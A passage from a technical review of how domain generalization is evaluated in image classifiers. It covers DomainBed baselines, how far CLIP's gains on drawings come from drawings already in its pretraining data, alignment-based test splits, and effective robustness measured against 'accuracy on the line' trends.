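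GENIE averages 66.9% on the five natural-image datasets with a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. ERM with the standard Adam optimizer gets 63.3%, and the best rival optimizer gets 65.3%, though Cho and colleagues copied both figures from another paper. The "5.69%" improvement over Adam in the text is relative, and the absolute difference is 3.6 points. GENIE has no lead over better baselines, since SWAD also averages 66.9% and ERM++ gets 67.6% even with the older pretrained weights, although ERM++ trains for longer and reuses its validation images.

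With a single training domain, CORAL has nothing to align, so GENIE with CORAL should be identical to GENIE alone. Their scores in the paper differ by 1.4 points on PACS and 2.2 on Office-Home, which gives an unintended measure of the noise in its results.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home with a frozen backbone. Freezing the backbone isolates the effect of the training objective, but most people fine-tune. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on PACS with photographs held out scored 95.0% with the paper's method, 95.1% with ERM and 95.2% with IRM. Photographs are the easiest test domain for a network pretrained on photographs, so the method might still have shown a gain with sketches held out.

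For CLIP, Li, Min and colleagues train prompts as experts on the training domains and use them to guide fine-tuning. This adds 1.1 points to a fine-tuned baseline of 77.0% over PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) merges models trained on separate domains and reports 4.7 points more than ERM, which averages 74.3% over the usual five datasets. Another published ERM average for a fine-tuned CLIP transformer on the same datasets is 61.1%. These two ERM averages differ by 13.2 points, more than either method gains. In *ERM++*, averaging the weights of specialist ResNet-50s, one per domain, scored two points lower than averaging the weights of a single network at different steps of training on all domains.

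Most of a published gain can disappear when the methods are rerun. On Terra Incognita, IB-ERM, which adds an information bottleneck to ERM, has a published score of 56.4%, ten points above the usual 46.1% for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods and got 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM. On Office-Home, IB-ERM scored 1.5 points below ERM.

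### Baselines worth running today

The first baseline should be ERM with weight averaging, a short linear probe before fine-tuning, and enough training steps to converge. It should start from the same pretrained weights as the new method. The ERM++ recipe is a reasonable default and takes little compute to tune, since it only needs a search over training length and learning-rate schedule. Running plain DomainBed ERM as well lets readers compare the results with those in older papers.

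The second baseline should be a linear classifier on frozen features, particularly for large pretrained networks. Zhu and colleagues get 93.8% on PACS this way with a mid-sized DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, and ERM++ gets 96.8% after fine-tuning a network of that type. A new method that scores between the two has gained less than ordinary fine-tuning can. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* compares its rivals with linear probing across many backbones and finds that only its own method clearly beats linear probing on all of them. That result comes from the people who proposed the method, but the comparison is the right one to make. For CLIP, the table should also include zero-shot classification.

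Among the specialized methods, CORAL best represents alignment, although it doesn't beat ERM on every benchmark. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists it at 83.5% on PACS, against 83.8% for ERM. MIRO is a natural baseline for a new method meant to protect pretrained features, and SWAD for one meant to find flat minima. Mixup takes almost no effort to add. An augmentation aimed at the known difference between domains, such as random changes of stain colour for tissue slides, may be the hardest baseline to beat.

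Experimenters testing on new visual styles can leave out GroupDRO and IRM. GroupDRO belongs in a test where familiar groups change in frequency, with early stopping during training and worst-group accuracy as the metric. IRM belongs in a test where the relationship between a feature and the label changes between training domains, if the experimenter can explain how they chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ without looking at the test domain.

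## Checking what the model already saw in pretraining

The sketches held out from PACS are an unseen domain only if the backbone saw no sketches in pretraining. For a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, that's nearly true. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renditions (drawings, paintings and similar pictures) make up about 1% of ImageNet's training images. For LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images that researchers often use to train CLIP, it estimates about 14% after duplicates are removed. That is about 28 million pictures, almost 3,000 times as many as PACS contains.

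Pretraining data can contain copies of the test images or other images in the same style. An evaluator can search for copies and delete them, but deleting a whole style is much harder. A network that never saw a particular sketch of a dog may still have learned a lot from a million other sketches.

### Leaks from ImageNet

ImageNet backbones can compromise a test too, because some of the usual test domains are ordinary photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* looks for such cases by comparing a linear probe, which relies mostly on pretrained features, with fine-tuning, which changes the whole network. If the probe does at least as well, most of the accuracy probably came from pretraining. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labelled images. The distance from ImageNet is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares how two sets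 of images are distributed in a network's features.

| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ordinary photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
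| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

The probe outperforms fine-tuning in the three domains closest to ImageNet but does much worse on the sketches. This is good evidence that pretraining accounts for most of the accuracy in those three domains, but it doesn't prove a leak. Fine-tuning can also damage useful features, as Kumar and colleagues argued in theoretical work, so the probe might do better even if the test domain has no special resemblance to ImageNet.

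The paper recommends training either from random weights or from self-supervised weights learned from ImageNet's images without their labels. With weights from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, the probe averages 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning averages 57.3%, so the warning sign disappears. But MoCo-v2 learned from the same photographs, so using its weights removes only the influence of the labels. A weak probe can also have other causes. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, the probe reached 7.5% and fine-tuning 53.8%. It seems more likely that this probe failed to train than that the backbone was clean.

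Training from random weights removes the leak completely, but accuracy falls sharply. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, trained a ResNet-50 this way. It averaged 28.0% on DomainBed's five natural-image datasets, with 36.3% on PACS and 7.6% on DomainNet. When accuracy is this low, comparing methods is a poor guide to how they would perform in practice.

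Changing the weights also changes the ranking of methods. Among the ten methods that *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compares, RSC rises from seventh place to second with MoCo-v2 weights, and Fishr, another method that seeks invariance across domains, falls from third to eighth. Some of this movement is noise. With self-supervised vision transformers, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh, and the new runs also used a smaller hyperparameter search than the old ones. The paper also argues that rankings with self-supervised weights agree better with rankings from random weights (correlations of 0.58 and 0.60) than rankings with supervised weights do (0.26). With ten methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so none of these three is. SWAD comes first every time, which is the most solid result.

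The paper also proposes a way to limit the damage from oracle selection, which is to make one trained model serve several test domains. If $a_k(h)$ is the accuracy on test domain $k$ with hyperparameters $h$, then

$$\max_h\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k(h)\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h a_k(h),$$

because a single setting can't be better than the best setting for each domain. The researchers measured the effect on NICO++, a set of 88,866 photographs of 60 classes in six kinds of surroundings, such as grass and water. On three of its domains, oracle selection raised the average by 1.26 points when each domain had its own setting and by 0.72 when all three shared one. On the other three, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10. So several test domains reduce this leak but don't remove it.

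### Copies of test images in web data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognized up to 69% of the sketches that had copies, compared with about 49% of all sketches. If the copies explain that whole difference, they raise the total score by only about $0.031\times(69-49)\approx0.6$ points.

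They then removed much more than copies. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to $t$, measuring similarity as the cosine between CLIP embeddings. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million training images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ImageNet would get about 14%, so close matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

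But the deletion left many drawings in the data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals could stay. The group later found that a version pruned against six test sets at once still contained more than 11 million renditions.

### Training CLIP without drawings

For the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues aimed to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, tattoos on a visible arm and other mixtures formed a third, ambiguous class. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and raised the confidence thresholds until 98% of the validation images assigned to a domain belonged there. The classifiers then identified 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions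 (LAION-Rendition) in a deduplicated version of LAION. The strict thresholds left nearly two thirds of the images in neither set.

They then trained small CLIP models from random weights on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five natural test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, and on seven rendition test sets, including ImageNet-R and the DomainNet sketches. They had first removed images from each test set that didn't clearly belong to its domain.

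| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on a random sample of the same size. That ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so there's no sign that adding more natural images alone would close the gap.

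The researchers didn't match the objects shown in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, so replacing photographs with renditions may also have changed how often each class appears. However, a drop this large is hard to attribute to class frequencies alone. LAION-Natural also isn't perfectly clean, and if any drawings remain in it, CLIP's true accuracy on an unseen style would be even lower than 17.8%.

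Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by 0.7 points and raised it on renditions by 23. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what models learn from photographs carries over. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is less clear, because the paper's text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, while the caption of the matching plot gives 1:1 to 3:1.

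The test sets also mix domains. The researchers counted 111 renditions in a random sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's photograph domain. A model trained on those "photographs" with the sketches held out has therefore already been trained on some drawings, even if its backbone was pretrained on no renditions.

### What diverse data does for CLIP

These results narrow down an earlier finding about why CLIP does so well on new test sets. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and CLIP's loss function. They concluded that the variety of the images is the main cause. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training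 images and trained one network with the captions and another with class labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust. They also matched the accuracy of CLIP training on 15 million Flickr images without using a language model, by searching the captions for class names and training on those as labels.

"Variety" in the training data could mean many kinds of photographs, or it could mean that the data include the test domain. Training on LAION-Natural distinguishes the two. CLIP models trained on it keep their advantage over ImageNet classifiers on unusual photographs, such as those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but lose most of it on drawings. So training on a wide range of photographs seems to help models generalize to new photographs, but good results on drawings mostly require drawings in the training data.

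In *Perception Encoder* (2025), further training on 17 million captioned videos raised the network's accuracy on ObjectNet from 85.8% to 87.5%, but on ImageNet only from 83.3% to 83.7%. The gain may be larger on ObjectNet because videos show objects from more angles than web photographs do, but the new captions could also have helped.

### Images that the backbone already matches to their labels

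Retraining CLIP takes days on several processors, and it's impossible if the training data are private. Teterwak and colleagues instead use the backbone to score each test image. For an image $x$ with class name $y$, the alignment score is

$$A(x,y)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(y)}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(y)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ is the image encoder and $f_T$ encodes a text such as "a photo of a dog". Both encoders are in their state before any training on the task. The score is high if pretraining has already placed the image close to its correct label.

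They first removed test images below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as text, which CLIP can read. They then split the rest at 0.21 into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. They trained on the complete datasets, with one domain held out as usual.

The lower filter also removes some of the hardest correctly labelled images. It discards 12.4% of VLCS, but when the researchers checked labels by hand, only 9% of those between 0.10 and 0.15 were wrong, and 14% of those between 0.05 and 0.10. The filter still lets through some mislabelled images, since 23% of the Terra Incognita labels between 0.15 and 0.20 were wrong.

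Each table cell gives accuracy on well-aligned images and then on poorly aligned ones. All methods start from the same CLIP model. Three are new here: SAGM looks for flat minima, attention tuning trains only the attention layers, and VL2V-SD trains the network to reproduce a mix of CLIP's image and text outputs. MPA is model parameter averaging.

| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home | PACS | Terra Incognita | VLCS | Average | Average, unsplit |
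|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.9 / 26.3 | 88.9 / 48.1 | 98.5 / 81.4 | 36.8 / 4.5 | 95.9 / 80.2 | 79.0 / 48.1 | 71.5 |
| CORAL | 63.3 / 22.3 | 76.1 / 42.6 | 84.3 / 74.1 | 42.9 / 16.0 | 86.5 / 74.0 | 70.6 / 45.8 | 65.0 |
| ERM | 63.1 / 22.3 | 78.1 / 42.9 | 87.1 / 76.9 | 42.0 / 16.5 | 85.3 / 76.4 | 71.1 / 47.0 | 65.5 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 64.4 / 22.7 | 78.5 / 43.4 | 90.3 / 78.6 | 40.9 / 23.1 | 86.0 / 70.7 | 72.0 / 47.7 | 66.3 |
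| SAGM | 64.3 / 23.0 | 79.5 / 44.5 | 90.1 / 74.2 | 44.0 / 19.3 | 88.0 / 73.3 | 73.2 / 46.9 | 67.3 |
| Attention tuning | 69.2 / 26.8 | 84.8 / 51.4 | 96.4 / 84.2 | 53.0 / 20.3 | 88.7 / 76.1 | 78.4 / 51.8 | 72.7 |
| SWAD | 72.3 / 28.6 | 84.8 / 49.9 | 94.6 / 79.1 | 52.7 / 21.0 | 88.5 / 77.0 | 78.6 / 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MPA | 73.6 / 29.6 | 85.1 / 51.0 | 95.4 / 82.7 | 54.4 / 22.2 | 90.7 / 79.5 | 79.8 / 53.0 | 73.6 |
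| VL2V-SD | 78.1 / 31.8 | 91.4 / 56.6 | 98.0 / 85.0 | 48.1 / 15.9 | 92.4 / 79.1 | 81.6 / 53.7 | 74.9 |
| MIRO | 72.4 / 28.4 | 88.8 / 56.6 | 97.6 / 84.7 | 58.9 / 18.5 | 91.0 / 73.7 | 81.7 / 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO and SWAD | 77.0 / 32.0 | 90.5 / 59.0 | 97.6 / 85.4 | 62.1 / 21.1 | 91.1 / 78.9 | 83.6 / 55.3 | 77.0 |
| MIRO and MPA | 78.2 / 33.1 | 90.7 / 60.0 | 98.1 / 87.8 | 62.6 / 24.9 | 91.0 / 80.3 | 84.1 / 57.2 | 77.7 |
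| CLIPood | 78.9 / 33.9 | 90.9 / 63.9 | 97.7 / 87.2 | 63.5 / 19.9 | 92.5 / 80.7 | 84.7 / 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on the target domain too | 81.6 / 48.8 | 88.5 / 61.9 | 97.8 / 92.9 | 93.4 / 83.2 | 93.8 / 92.4 | 91.0 / 75.8 | 86.8 |

CLIPood classifies 84.7% of the well-aligned images and 57.1% of the poorly aligned ones correctly, compared with 71.1% and 47.0% for ERM. A model that also trained on images from the target domain gets 91.0% and 75.8%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining provides and fail to learn new features that generalize.

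The scores support a weaker conclusion, because the poorly aligned images are also harder. Even the model trained on the target domain does 15 points worse on them, so their difficulty could account for about half of CLIPood's 28-point drop. Small objects are one likely reason these images are harder, since alignment rises with object size in most of the datasets. The researchers also chose the 0.21 cutoff based on where a fine-tuned classifier's accuracy starts to climb, which makes a large gap more likely.

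CLIPood outperforms zero-shot CLIP by 5.7 points on well-aligned images and 9.0 on poorly aligned ones, so fine-tuning helped more where pretraining had helped less. On PACS, it corrected 70 of zero-shot CLIP's errors on well-aligned images but introduced 179 new ones. On poorly aligned images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15. There is still much more left to gain on the poorly aligned images, where CLIPood closes about one third of the gap between ERM and the model trained on the target domain, compared with about two thirds on well-aligned images.

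### Why Terra Incognita stands out

Most of the remaining gap between CLIPood and the model trained on the target domain comes from Terra Incognita. On that dataset's well-aligned images, CLIPood scores 63.5% and the model trained on the target domain scores 93.4%. On its poorly aligned images, the scores are 19.9% and 83.2%. On the well-aligned images of the other four datasets, the two models average 90.0% and 90.4%.

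People rarely post camera-trap pictures with captions, and the cameras often take them at night and with the animal half out of the frame. Zero-shot CLIP recognizes only 36.8% of even the well-aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues point out that camera-trap images average about 0.26 in alignment, compared with 0.28 in the datasets where fine-tuned models do best. This difference can't fully explain the poor results, because CLIPood comes within three points of the target-trained model on another dataset with a similar average.

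The comparison score may also be too high. The target-trained model was trained on 80% of the images in every domain and tested on the other 20%. If that split was random, as in DomainBed, nearly identical frames from the same burst ended up in both the training and test sets. Part of the 30-point gap would then come from memorized bursts, and part from familiar backgrounds.

### Similar images or well-learned images?

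Teterwak and colleagues argue that alignment explains accuracy better than similarity to pretraining images does. They found exact copies of benchmark images in LAION-400M, yet similarity predicted accuracy only weakly after fine-tuning. When they split the test images by similarity to the nearest LAION image, accuracy on the more similar half was higher by 1.6 points on PACS, 8.5 on Office-Home and 17.7 on Terra Incognita, but lower by 2.6 on VLCS. They reason, plausibly, that a close match helps little if its caption doesn't mention the object.

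But alignment is measured on the finished backbone, and the researchers make no claim about how it arises. It comes close to measuring whether CLIP already classifies the image correctly, so it is expected to predict accuracy. The LAION-Natural experiment is much better evidence about causes because it changed the training data and measured the effect. The two results are compatible, since pretraining on captioned drawings presumably helps align drawings with their labels.

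A test with other backbones also suggests that alignment partly measures how hard an image is. DINOv2 learns from images without text, so its own alignment can't be measured. On the split made with CLIP, a fine-tuned DINOv2 correctly classifies 87.4% of the well-aligned Office-Home images and 58.9% of the poorly aligned ones, close to CLIP's 90.7% and 60.0% with the same method. DINOv2 may have learned from similar web images, but differences in difficulty would explain the similar results just as well.

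### Does contamination void the test?

Whether pretraining on similar images undermines a test result depends on what the result is meant to show. A company that wants to sort clip art should prefer a backbone pretrained on a lot of clip art, and the backbone's accuracy on the company's own new images is a valid result. Broad pretraining is a legitimate solution for this purpose, and possibly the best one available. The score would be misleading only if the pretraining data included copies of the test images.

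A researcher can't show that a new loss function helps a network generalize from photographs and paintings to sketches by testing it on a backbone that already handles sketches, because the improvement might come from preserving features learned in pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends the strongest available weights for practical use and less contaminated weights for comparing methods. Using the same backbone for every method doesn't fully solve the problem, because a contaminated backbone favours whichever method changes it least.

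Broad pretraining also helps only with domains that the web covers. Hospital scans and camera-trap images are the clearest exceptions, and failures on them are the most likely to matter.

### Current scores on the ImageNet test sets

Web-trained networks now do very well on test sets that were hard for ImageNet classifiers. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured zero-shot accuracy for several networks under the same protocol. PE-Core is the network from *Perception Encoder*, and IronViT comes from the carmaker Xpeng.

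| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 73.5 |
| SigLIP2-So400M | 83.8 | 77.8 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 76.0 |
| C-RADIOv4-SO400M | 81.1 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 |
| IronViT, standard attention | 83.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 71.2 |
| IronViT, hybrid attention | 82.9 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 93.5 | 70.2 |

The largest PE-Core network scores 85.2% on ImageNet and averages 86.2% over the other four sets. *Perception Encoder* lists 86.3% on both measures for CoCa, an older proprietary network, so the top scores have barely changed. On ObjectNet, the paper lists 84.7% for PE-Core-L, 84.4% for a SigLIP2 network of similar size, and 87.6% for LiT-22B, a proprietary network with about 22 billion parameters.

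A standard ResNet-50 gets 36% on ImageNet-R, so 95% is an improvement of 59 points. This improvement isn't evidence of generalization to an unseen style, because PE-Core trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images and SigLIP2 on 10 billion. On ImageNet-Sketch, which, unlike ImageNet-R, has all of ImageNet's classes, SigLIP2 still scores 8 points lower than on ImageNet, and PE-Core-L scores 10 points lower.

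IronViT was trained on fewer than 100 million selected images to imitate larger networks, including the largest PE-Core. A search of IronViT's own training images would therefore miss any leak from images used only to train those larger networks.

### Checks an evaluator can run

A check for overlap with pretraining data can start with a list of the data used to train the backbone and any network it learned from. If the images are public, researchers can use embeddings to search them for near-copies of the test images, inspect the closest matches by eye, and report accuracy with and without the affected test images.

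The next step is to estimate how much of the pretraining data comes from the test domain. One person can label a random sample of a thousand images in about an hour, judging by the pace of the LAION annotator. A share of 10% will be obvious in such a sample. If the sample contains no images from the test domain, we can be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.3%. But a set of 5.4 billion images could then still include 16 million drawings, as many as LAION-Rendition contains.

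If the pretraining data are private, researchers can compare zero-shot classification, a linear probe and full fine-tuning on the test domain. If the first two match full fine-tuning, the score mostly reflects the backbone. Researchers can then repeat the main comparison with a backbone whose pretraining data are known. The public CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural suit tests on drawings, and self-supervised ImageNet weights are a reasonable second choice. If a method's advantage disappears on the cleaner backbone, the method was probably preserving features learned in pretraining.

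Splitting the test images by alignment is worthwhile for any CLIP backbone, since it needs no retraining. Evaluators should set the alignment threshold before looking at any method's accuracy, and check the labels of low-alignment images by hand instead of deleting them all. They should also report results on both subsets for zero-shot CLIP and a model trained on the target domain. If the images come from camera traps, they should hold out whole bursts or days.

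## Judging a score against accuracy on familiar data

A classifier may score higher on an unseen domain only because it is more accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is the better choice for labeling the shifted images. But it loses 14 points under the shift while the first loses 5, so its one-point lead is weak evidence that its design helps with new domains. Judging that requires knowing what an ordinary classifier with 90% on the standard test would score on the shifted one.

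### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data across more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted each model's two accuracies as a point. For most pairs, the points fell close to a line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, regularization or training length, or training it on as little as 1% of the images, moved it along the line but not off it.

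The line is straight only on stretched axes. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes eventually predicts something impossible. Miller and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. The trend is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b.$$

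Taori and colleagues use the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the axes in much the same way.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Test images | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
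| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The last row hardly counts as a precise trend, although the paper lists it as one. Camelyon17 shows no linear trend. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the scatter.

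Pretraining can also shift the trend line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW. On iWildCam they followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning mattered too. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues cite a finding by Andreassen and colleagues that pretrained models lie above the trend early in fine-tuning and drift back to it by the end. A fair baseline trend should therefore come from models with the same pretraining as the new one, trained to completion.

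### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the trend into a measurement. Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$, after converting back to ordinary percentages. They fit the line only to models trained without any special method for robustness. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

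If $f'$ is the model you get by applying some method to a model $f$, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f')-\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trend predicts 65% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, and 71% for one with 85%. The baseline model lies exactly on the trend, and three methods change that model in different ways.

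| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Trend predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 65 | 65 | 0 | |
| A | 80 | 70 | 65 | +5 | +5 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 71 | −1 | +5 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 45 | +5 | −15 |

Models A and B have the same OOD accuracy, but B's gain is no more than you'd expect from a generally better classifier. Model C beats the trend by as much as A does, but it isn't worth using because its accuracy on the shifted images is 15 points below the baseline's. A method for new domains needs to beat both the trend and the baseline's OOD accuracy.

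The prediction for C comes from the probit line through the two given points, with $a\approx0.86$ and $b\approx-0.34$. A straight line through the same points on ordinary axes would predict an accuracy of −1% for a model with 25% ID accuracy, where the probit line predicts 18%. Extrapolation is risky even on the right axes, because at 95% ID accuracy the probit and logit lines through these points differ by about half a percentage point, which is as large as some gains that papers report.

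Sampling error also matters. With 10,000 test images and 70% accuracy, the standard error of the score is about 0.5 points, so model B's −1 would be about two standard errors from zero. With 1,000 images, it would be less than one. The line adds further uncertainty, especially when it is fitted to only a few baseline models.

### What left the trend in 2020

Of the 204 ImageNet classifiers in the study that introduced these measures, 78 were ordinary models, and the trend line was fitted to those. Another 86 used an explicit robustness method, such as special data augmentation or adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. The line fit closely on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$), and hardly any of the 86 scored above it.

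Among accurate models, the main exceptions to the trend had trained on far more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, which also learned from 300 million Google images, reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection was 0.2 points below the trend, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. When Taori and colleagues trained on fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images or 125 of the classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Later CLIP models rose much further above the trend on drawings, mostly because their training data contained drawings.

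Adversarial training shows why the second measure is necessary. On a test that scores models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. They lost less accuracy than expected on this test, but they were less accurate on familiar data to begin with.

Interventions helped more on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7, with a relative robustness of 5.7. So the finding that interventions don't help applies more to new photographs of familiar objects than to the drawings and toys in ImageNet-R.

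Robustness to artificial shifts was only weakly linked to robustness to natural ones. Among models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and at −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions didn't make models much more robust to newly collected photographs.

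A single line doesn't fit every test set. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter the images scored close to chance. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at the ResNet-50.

### Why the trend is linear

Standard theory bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions. This allows OOD accuracy to fall anywhere in a wide band around ID accuracy, so the theory doesn't predict a linear relationship between the two.

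In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the observation that different models make similar mistakes. If two models with 60% and 80% accuracy made independent errors, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on $0.6\times0.2=12\%$ of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. Better models correctly classify most of the images that weaker models do, plus some others.

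Suppose three perfectly ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second gets right everything the first does plus one group of images, A, and the third adds another group, B. If the new distribution contains both groups in roughly the old proportions, each step up in ID accuracy brings a similar step in OOD accuracy, and the points lie near a line. If A grows to 40% of images and B disappears, the OOD accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the points would no longer lie near a line. A linear trend therefore also requires the shift to be moderate.

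Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra construct three models with independent errors and a shift about as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. The middle model is 16 points off the line through the other two, whereas their theorem limits this distance to 5.5 points for ordered models. Their account explains known trends well but isn't much use for predicting new ones, because checking whether a shift is moderate in their sense requires labelled images from the new domain.

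Miller and colleagues offer a model that also explains the probit axes. There are two equally common classes, $y=\pm1$, and an image is a vector of $d$ numbers with mean $y\mu$ and independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. In the new domain, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is now just a number, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

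$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last fraction is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or 0.003 for the 100,000 dimensions in the simulation. Every classifier therefore lies close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

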